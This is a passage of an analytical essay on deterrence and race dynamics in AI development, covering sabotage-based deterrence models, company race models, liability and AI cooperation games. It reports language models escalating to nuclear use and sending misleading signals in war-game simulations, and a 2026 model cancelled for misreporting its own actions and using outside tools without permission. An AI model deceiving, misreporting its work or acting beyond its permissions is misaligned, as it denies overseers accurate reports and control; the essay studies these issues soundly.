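A leader who sees subjugation as the alternative to victory might well value victory at 1,000. If supremacy is a sacred value that the leader won't trade for anything, no q below 1 is enough to deter them. The third row reflects an objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that the threat of sabotage adds little, because a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. In the last row, a 20% chance of losing control, valued at −300, reduces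 the value of completing the project to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Evidence that superintelligence is hard to control would therefore make leaders much easier to deter, if they believed it.

Estimating q requires several judgements. If the rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project in time, a 90% chance of being willing to strike and an 80% chance of stopping the project, q is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. That is just below the threshold in the original example, even though each of the three conditions is at least 80% likely to be met.

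Misjudgement does less harm if sabotage is effective. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its attempt would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens it with other harm even if the attempt succeeds. Suppose two states each have a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding to race. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If sabotage stops four in five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is only 18%. Denial can therefore stop a reckless project without changing its leader's mind, whereas punishment, like MAD, depends entirely on the leader's judgement. But every act of sabotage might start a war, so MAIM still works better when leaders judge the odds correctly and nobody has to carry out the threat.

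### Which objections concern rationality?

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Both lists mix facts about AI with claims about how leaders think. We can separate the two kinds by asking whether an objection would disappear if every leader reasoned perfectly. The replies in the table come from Hendrycks and Khoja.

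| Objection | Would perfect reasoning remove it? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| There is no clear red line | No | Fully automated AI research is one, and vague threats can also deter |
| States can't see rivals' progress clearly | No | This makes any race dangerous, and MAIM encourages inspections |
| A state may not know who sabotaged it | No | The risk of sabotage deters, whoever carries it out |
| Sabotage may only cause delay | No | AI projects are exposed, and protecting them takes time and money |
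| Leaders may not grasp what superintelligence could do | Partly, if good evidence exists | Analysts in both countries already understand the stakes |
| A leader may race at any cost | Not if the leader wants victory enough | Escalating sabotage would still slow the project and reveal the leader's intentions |

Abecassis considers the lack of clear, observable red lines the main problem. AI takes over AI research gradually, so a state can approach full automation without ever taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja answer with the example of the American power grid. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without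 saying how destructive, and no rival has taken the grid down. This is only weak evidence that vague red lines deter, because those rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid anyway.

The two sides also disagree about how much time rivals would have. Abecassis warns that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, getting from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. If it took days, even a leader with perfect judgement would have little chance to respond.

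Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that the plan for getting them is circular. States are supposed to win access to a rival's AI projects by threatening sabotage, yet without that access they may not know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but that would be closer to blackmail. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

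Doubts about whether sabotage works come partly from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. Root (2026) reaches a similar result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a one-shot game in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Two perfectly rational states could therefore constantly carry out their threats instead of deterring each other.

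The reply about attribution is hard to reconcile with another of Hendrycks and Khoja's replies. They say a state can use early, limited sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. But a rival that blames a failed training run on a software bug, or on a third country, won't receive that signal. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project, but the rival learns where the limits are only if it knows who sabotaged it and why.

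Some objections do concern how leaders reason. Wildeford and Delaney argue that governments see AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, and may be slow to revise that view even if their interests change. (Iran weakened this taboo in March 2026 by bombing Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.) They add that an American president might reject a sensible settlement with China because it would look like giving in to blackmail. Delaney also says China has issued so many "final warnings" without acting on them that the United States might mistake a real one for a bluff.

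Abecassis requires only that leaders take costs and benefits into account, not that they be perfectly rational. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions, including rationality, came under strain. That record shows that deterrence can survive some bad judgement, but not how much, because nobody knows how far luck explains the absence of nuclear war.

### Do deterrence theories need rational leaders?

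Political scientists argued over this question in 1989, in a special issue of the journal *World Politics*. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended rational deterrence theory. Like Friedman, they held that the theory is about leaders' choices, not how leaders think. They also objected to the evidence against it, which came mostly from detailed studies of crises. A crisis usually begins when deterrence has already started to fail, so a researcher who studies only crises will miss the occasions when a threat kept the peace.

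Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that the theory leaves out what usually drives a challenge. In their view, leaders who feel vulnerable at home or abroad often convince themselves that a risky move will succeed. Argentina's military government, for example, was unpopular and in economic trouble when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and wrongly expected Britain would not fight to take them back. Lebow and Stein also rejected most of the cases in a well-known data set on deterrence, because they found no good evidence that one side had planned to attack or that the other had tried to deter it.

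Achen and Snidal are right that a leader can respond to a threat without calculating W / (W + L), so proof that leaders don't do this calculation would not refute MAIM. But a theory that is right about most leaders is less reassuring when only two or three states can build superintelligence and a single success might be decisive. The deterrence condition also can't be used to predict whether a leader will be deterred until someone estimates W, L and q as that leader sees them. In the Falklands case, the problem lay entirely in the junta's estimate of q.

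Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes several common errors that leaders make. They fit new information to what they already believe, see a rival's behaviour as more planned and centralized than it is, and assume the rival can tell that their own intentions are peaceful. Jervis also argued that threats restrain an aggressor who is looking for weakness but provoke a state that is arming out of fear. A leader who can't tell which kind of rival they face doesn't know whether sabotaging a data centre will slow the race or speed it up.

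Leaders could make such errors more easily with AI than with missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes, and that current tests of it are imprecise. Each side could go to war confident of winning, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

Formal models of the race often exclude misjudgment. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way. This isolates the incentives to race that exist even without any misunderstanding, but the model can't show what happens when one country sees a prize worth 1,000 and the other sees a useful but ordinary technology.

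### When the saboteur misjudges

The state that threatens sabotage has to judge the odds too. Suppose it would lose D if its rival gained dominance, and p is the probability that the rival's project will achieve this. Sabotage prevents the loss with probability s but carries an expected cost E from escalation. The state strikes when

p × s × D > E

With D = 1,000, s = 0.6 and E = 60, the state strikes if p is above 10%. If p is really 5% but its spies report 15%, it strikes a project it should have left alone. With D = 100, it would never strike, because even if the loss were certain, preventing it would not justify the risk.

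The belief that superintelligence brings total dominance therefore makes threats of sabotage more credible, because the saboteur would lose so much if its rival won. But it also makes a racing state harder to deter and false alarms more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues warn that intense suspicion and poor information could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this danger exists but attribute it to the race itself. They argue that rational states would escalate anyway without agreed limits and inspections, and that MAIM would at least give the escalation some structure.

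Two RAND studies examined how likely a preventive attack is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at a broad range of tasks. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reached the same conclusion. If the studies are right, the greater danger comes after one state has built AGI, when it might attack others to stop them from catching up, whereas MAIM is mainly a plan for the period before that.

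The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because a well-informed leader may be more inclined to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise about a sudden AGI breakthrough. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow, but someone might catch a mistake while following them.

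Leaders' ignorance about superintelligence can help prevent war for a while. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The same complacency would lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of their own AI.

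Mazarr prefers a strategy that depends less on good judgement. The United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and would disperse and protect their own. An attack would then achieve less, even if a leader wrongly thought it was time to launch one. The strategy assumes, as Mazarr expects, that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough decides everything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, whatever course AI takes. But a well-protected project is harder for outsiders to stop if its developers are about to lose control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that rivals could see some ways of hardening AI projects against sabotage as a drastic escalation.

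In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise the payoffs instead. They argue that winning the race may not bring complete domination, that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, and that a state can influence whether its rival races. A leader who accepted this would assign a lower W in the deterrence condition, so a weaker threat would be enough to deter them.

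### Can it help to seem irrational?

A careful leader's threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A person who seems unable or unwilling to weigh consequences can make threats that nobody would believe from a sensible one. Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance, in which a leader takes steps that might lead to war without promising to start one.

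Suppose sabotage would succeed 90% of the time, and a rival thinks a careful leader has a 20% chance of ordering it. Then q is only 18%. If the leader seems reckless and the rival puts that chance at 75% instead, q rises to 67.5%, which is just enough to deter the rival if W = 100 and L = 50.

But deterrence also requires a believable promise to leave the other side alone if it complies. Suppose the rival thinks such a reckless leader has a 30% chance of successfully sabotaging its AI even if it holds back. Holding back is then worth −0.3 × 50 = −15, while racing is worth 0.325 × 100 − 0.675 × 50 = −1.25. The rival therefore races, because the reputation for madness that made the threat credible also keeps the promise from being believable.

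Richard Nixon tried the strategy in October 1969 by ordering a secret nuclear alert, hoping to convince Soviet leaders that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. It did not bring the help he wanted from them. Broader evidence is mixed. Roseanne McManus's 2021 statistical study found that a reputation for madness hurt leaders' ability to deter challenges in general. In crises, it sometimes hurt them but could help under certain conditions. Joshua Schwartz's survey experiments, published in 2023, found limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries and significant drawbacks at home.

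MAIM needs a threat that lasts for years and that the other side can avoid by behaving well. McManus's result on general deterrence is therefore the most relevant, and it counts against the strategy of acting erratic. A truly erratic leader would do worse than one who pretends to be, since nobody could rely on either the threat or the promise not to carry it out.

### The shot over Cuba

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet generals in Cuba had been unable to reach their commander and ordered the launch without approval from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In Washington, President Kennedy's advisers did not know this and wondered whether Moscow had decided to escalate.

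Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States should respond to such an attack by striking the missile site responsible. Their reasoning was sound under the unitary-actor assumption, which treats any Soviet missile launch as the Soviet Union's choice. Kennedy held back, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles the next day. The episode fits Jervis's warning about seeing too much central planning. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, who similarly suggests that an AI programmed to assume rational actors might have made mistakes in the crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

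The same confusion could arise in many ways during a standoff over AI. A military hacking unit might do far more damage than its government intended, or a company might continue a training run that its government had promised to stop. Delaney treats the United States and China as unified actors for simplicity, but acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. Abecassis adds that a government may let its companies continue because it fears losing the lead if it intervenes. If the United States did this, China would be trying to deter a government that had not quite decided to race.

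### What language models do in a nuclear crisis

Leaders in a future crisis may take advice from AI systems, which could correct the leaders' errors or add new ones. Payne tested language models in such crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. According to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026), the models played 21 games totaling 329 turns, in scenarios such as border disputes, competition for scarce resources and threats to a regime's survival. They could choose actions ranging from surrender and diplomatic protest to full nuclear war.

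At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threatened strikes, but Payne writes, in a summary quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over*, that almost all games included actual use. Three quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The Jerusalem Post reports that threats tended to provoke escalation and that the models made almost no concessions, even when losing badly. When they did de-escalate, they usually only reduced the level of violence.

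The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs, sent misleading signals about their own intentions and assessed their own strategic abilities before acting, but this skill did not make them easier to deter.

These results are weaker evidence of how often deterrence fails in general. Every game began in a crisis, so Achen and Snidal's objection to case studies applies here too. The models also had no country to lose, and they may have treated the exercise as a war game in which bold moves are expected. Newer models have since replaced them. As Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but militaries already use such systems to advise human strategists. An adviser that rarely suggests concessions could do harm without controlling any weapons, because a leader under time pressure may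 look only at the options it presents.

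## Do arguments about AI companies racing assume rational companies?

AI companies compete with each other whatever their governments do. A company that spends six extra months on safety tests may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. So each company has a reason to cut its tests short, even if a disaster would hurt them all. The best-known formal version of this argument treats every company as an expected utility maximizer.

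### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

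A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

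s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time and there would have been no disaster.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must set its own safety at s − Δ or lower. The runner-up gains by doing this if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), so the leader must keep its safety level at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader wins with an AI that has an 80% chance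 of causing a disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, a result they call surprising. A team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks, and a leader that doesn't know a rival is close has less reason to hurry. Reducing enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because having more teams then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

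### Relaxing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues note that teams could reach these equilibria without calculating them, by repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to one another's cuts. But the model assumes that teams know the payoffs, estimate the risk correctly, act as single decision-makers and count disaster as a loss. The next table shows the effect of changing the behaviour of two teams that don't know anyone's capability, with e = 1 and μ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

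| Change | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 each | 50% |
| Both think the risk is a fifth lower than it is | 0.25 each | 75% |
| Both think the risk is half what it is | 0 each | 100% |
| Both think the risk is a quarter higher than it is | 0.7 each | 30% |
| Each picks 0.25 or 0.75 by tossing a coin | 0.5 on average | 59% |
| Each would rather have a disaster than see the other win (e = 2) | 0.25 each | 75% |
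| One takes no precautions, and the other knows it | 0 and 0.33 | 93% |
| One takes every precaution, and the other knows it | 1 and 0.82 | 12% |

Noise makes the race more dangerous even though average safety stays the same. When the coins land differently, the less careful team wins 88% of the time, so the race favours whichever team has erred toward recklessness. (The original model leaves out enmity above 1, but its formula still gives an equilibrium here.)

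The last row shows a way to reduce the danger other than perfect rationality. A team that always insists on complete safety makes its rival safer too, because the rival no longer has to cut corners to keep up. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but always safely, so its expected utility rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the rival didn't know about the commitment and kept its safety level at 0.5, the careful team's expected utility would fall to 0.125. Commitments to safety are therefore much more valuable when outsiders can verify them.

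Enmity (e) is what a team loses if a rival succeeds in its place, divided by what it loses if its own success turns into a disaster. Suppose a company values its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9. Then e is 0.1, and the company would choose complete safety in every case in the first table where no capabilities are known. If the company instead ignores the harm to others and counts only the loss of its own business, so that a disaster is worth 0, then e is 1, but the company is still rational.

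Misreading the payoffs can also change what kind of game the companies are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a company gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the danger of disaster reduced the payoff when both race to −1, racing would be the better choice only if the rival held back. Each company might still race in the hope that the other would give way.

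Real companies are not single decision-makers either. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and rehired him within the week (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Employees can also resist by leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, and quotes the head of an AI safety nonprofit who thought more researchers would leave if the company didn't pause some of its work. Suppose that for each unit of safety a company gave up, departures reduced its capability by half a unit. Cutting corners would then gain it only half as much ground, and the equilibrium safety of the two teams would double from 0.5 to 1. In this example, internal conflict makes the company safer even though it makes it less like an ideal agent.

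### Companies that copy success

Managers often copy whatever seems to work for others. In 2020 the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues published a model of an AI race in which companies tend to imitate those that earn more. Each company develops AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster, but a company that chooses it may lose everything it has gained.

Suppose the prize for winning is large, unsafe companies move twice as fast, and each has an 80% chance of losing everything. With the prize per step of progress as the unit, the payoffs are:

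| | Against a safe company | Against an unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Two rational companies that trusted each other would both stay safe, because each would earn 0.5 that way and only 0.4 by switching to unsafe development. Imitators instead copy whichever approach earns more on average. If half of all companies are safe, a safe company averages 0.25 and an unsafe one 0.3, so unsafe development spreads until every company earns 0.2. Safety spreads by imitation only if more than two thirds of companies start out safe.

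When unsafe companies are v times as fast as safe ones, the companies as a group do better if they are all safe, provided the risk is above 1 − 1/v. But in the long run, imitation favours safety only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 2, these thresholds are 50% and 83%. Between them, a rule that enforced safety would help everyone. Below 50%, it would slow progress that the companies were right to pursue, unless the danger also fell on outsiders.

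The race to cut corners therefore doesn't require companies to calculate. Companies that imitate others may do worse than companies that calculate, because they learn only from disasters that have already happened. If ten companies each run a 1% risk of disaster per year, there is a 61% chance that none of them has one in five years, and during that time the reckless companies would look like the successful ones.

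Experiments on climate cooperation offer a rough guide to how people handle shared risks. In a 2008 study by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, students in groups of six started with €40 each, and each group had to pay a total of €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members lost their remaining money with a fixed probability. When that probability was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target, compared with one at 50% and none at 10%. Refusing to pay made sense at 10%, since a student who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 after paying a fair share. At 90%, groups that fell short lost money that perfect cooperation would have saved. Companies may find cooperation harder than the students did, because the students knew the exact risk and target, and none of them could win a prize by finishing first.

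### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release doesn't require a race. Suppose releasing a system is worth −1 to the world, and each of five companies judges its value with an independent error of standard deviation 1. All five care only about the common good, and each releases the system if its own estimate is above zero. For that, a company has to overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens with probability 16%. The chance that at least one company releases is

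1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

or 58%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much. The companies' estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic one decides what happens.

Ideal reasoners would escape the curse without even talking to each other. Before acting, each would ask what the system is probably worth if everyone else has decided against releasing it, and would then demand a better estimate. In an example where the true value is itself random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each agent should act only on estimates above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. A threshold of 1 would help the five companies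 a great deal, and so would several simpler procedures:

| How the companies decide | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% |
| A company chosen in advance decides for all | 16% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% |
| They hold a majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% |

So the alarming conclusion depends on companies being less than ideally rational, which is a realistic assumption. In an experiment published in 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small items, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the Bayesian calculation, and recommend norms that don't require it, such as deferring to a vote or to existing institutions. Molecular biologists did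 something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together.

Companies also profit from a release, which makes the curse worse. If each company added a private gain of 0.5 to its estimate of the social value, each would release with probability 31%, and at least one would release with probability 84%. Shared evidence would reduce the risk. If all five relied on the same test and made the same error, the chance of release would fall to 16%, although all five would then be wrong together.

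The curse can also block agreements. If a pact to slow down is worth +1 to the world but needs all five companies, each has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so the pact fails 58% of the time. Conformity can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people often invoke the curse to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, but say it could still be too common in science now that scientists win prizes for being first.

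### Can liability and fines deter a company?

Governments could make recklessness unprofitable by making companies pay for the harm they cause. A rational company takes a precaution if skipping it would save less than the penalty the company expects. Suppose skipping a safety step saves $1 billion and creates a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage. A company that would have to pay in full expects to pay $5 billion in damages if it skips the step, so it takes the step.

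The table compares this with a $4 billion fine for skipping the step. Inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the omission whether or not an accident follows, so the expected fine is $2 billion.

| Company | Gain from skipping | Damages it expects to pay | Under liability alone | Under the fine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | $1 billion | $5 billion | Takes the step | Takes the step |
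| Has only $50 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Skips it | Takes the step |
| Founder thinks the risk is a tenth of what it is | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Skips it | Takes the step |
| Founder discounts later payments by 20% a year, and courts take ten years | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Skips it | Takes the step |
| Founder thinks reaching the goal sooner is worth another $10 billion | $11 billion | $5 billion | Skips it | Skips it |

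A rational company with $50 billion would ignore nine tenths of the damage from a $500 billion disaster, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. Economists call such companies judgment-proof, and better reasoning would only make them more aware of the cap. In the race model, the cap raises e, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for the company relative to a disaster, because it reduces the company's loss from a disaster but not from a rival's victory. Compulsory insurance could help, though no insurer could cover the largest disasters. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies would pay while they could still afford to.

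Fines for skipping precautions depend less on a company's judgement. The founder who underestimates the risk still complies, because the fine applies even without an accident, but only if they believe the inspectors will notice. The founder with a mission is harder to deter. A larger fine might work if they would compromise the mission to avoid a large enough loss, but not if they would accept any loss to pursue it. In that case, a regulator would need the power to block the release, just as a state can use sabotage to stop a reckless rival when threats have failed.

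### The 2026 episodes

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model release because of safety tests, which may seem to contradict the race argument. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

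OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra disproves only a crude version of the argument, in which competition always overrides safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model usually predicts that companies will take some precautions. Cancelling the model may also have cost OpenAI fairly little money. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. An agent that misreports its own actions might also have driven customers away. A profit maximizer, a company with a firm safety rule and one afraid of losing more staff could all have made the same choice. It would be more revealing if a company withheld a reliable and profitable model while a rival was overtaking it.

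One company's restraint also does little to reduce the unilateralist's curse. If one of the five companies in the example could be trusted never to release, the chance of a harmful release would fall only from 58% to 50%. Companies judge these risks differently. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some model work in August, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But the two companies were judging different models, so they could both have been right.

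On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down together (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and argued that limits on the pace of progress would need coordination between companies and help from governments. This access fits the finding that safety commitments work better when rivals can verify them. However, evaluators could bring back the danger of too much information if they published how capable a company's models were.

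The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers allege that the leaders' statements amounted to an unlawful agreement to compete less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

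That phrase is useful evidence that people inside the companies see their situation much as the race model does. The lawsuit doesn't show that the companies reached an agreement or that any of them slowed down. A company gives up little by publicly supporting a slowdown, and doing so can serve its interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for restraint. In the race model, suppose everyone knows the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 0.5. Without an agreement, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, so its expected utility is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If all teams agreed on complete safety, the leader would get 1 and the runner-up 0.5. Both would gain, and the leader would gain more, so a selfish leader would make the same proposal as a sincere one.

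The suit could still affect what companies do, because the threat of a penalty deters cooperation as well as recklessness. The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down alone. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that companies needn't wait for one. If a company expects $1 billion in benefits from a pact and sees a 20% chance of $10 billion in antitrust damages, its expected damages of $2 billion exceed the benefits, so it should stay out even if the pact would make everyone safer.

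## Can AI systems cooperate if their reasoning is limited or noisy?

AI systems that trade or share work with one another may have to cooperate without the negotiators and legal permission that a pact between companies needs. Two ideal players who meet once in the prisoner's dilemma both defect, so each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. They can avoid this result by playing repeatedly, by reading each other's code, or by reasoning that similar players will choose alike. None of these methods requires ideal rationality, and perfect reasoning sometimes makes cooperation harder.

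### Playing the same partner again

A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits the strategy to Anatol Rapoport and says it became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes cooperate in every round and each get 3 per round. A player who defects once gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2. If it then returns to cooperating, it loses 3 in the next round, when its partner retaliates. If another round follows with probability w, the expected loss is 3w, so defecting once brings no net gain on average when w is at least 2/3.

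This strategy requires remembering one move, but no theory of how the partner thinks. Ideal players who know which round is the last can do worse. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect then, and by backward induction they defect in every earlier round. This reasoning works only if each player is sure the other will follow it. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other player's rationality can make it worthwhile to cooperate until near the end.

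Noise is a bigger problem for tit-for-tat. Suppose each player occasionally makes the wrong move by accident. One mistaken defection leads to what *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes as a sequence of alternating cooperation and defection. The players take turns retaliating for each other's last retaliation, and average 2.5 per round. This continues until another mistake, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half alternating, and a quarter in mutual defection:

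¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would earn the same. Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. Even if only 1% of moves are mistakes, the expected payoff falls to about 2.6 by round 50.

Generous tit-for-tat fixes this by ignoring a defection with some probability g. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes it as the most forgiving strategy that still gives the partner a reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, g can be at most 1/3. A single defection gains 2, and retaliation, which loses the defector 3, follows with probability 1 − g, so defecting brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2. At g = 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. If 1% of moves are mistakes, the pair now averages 2.97 per round.

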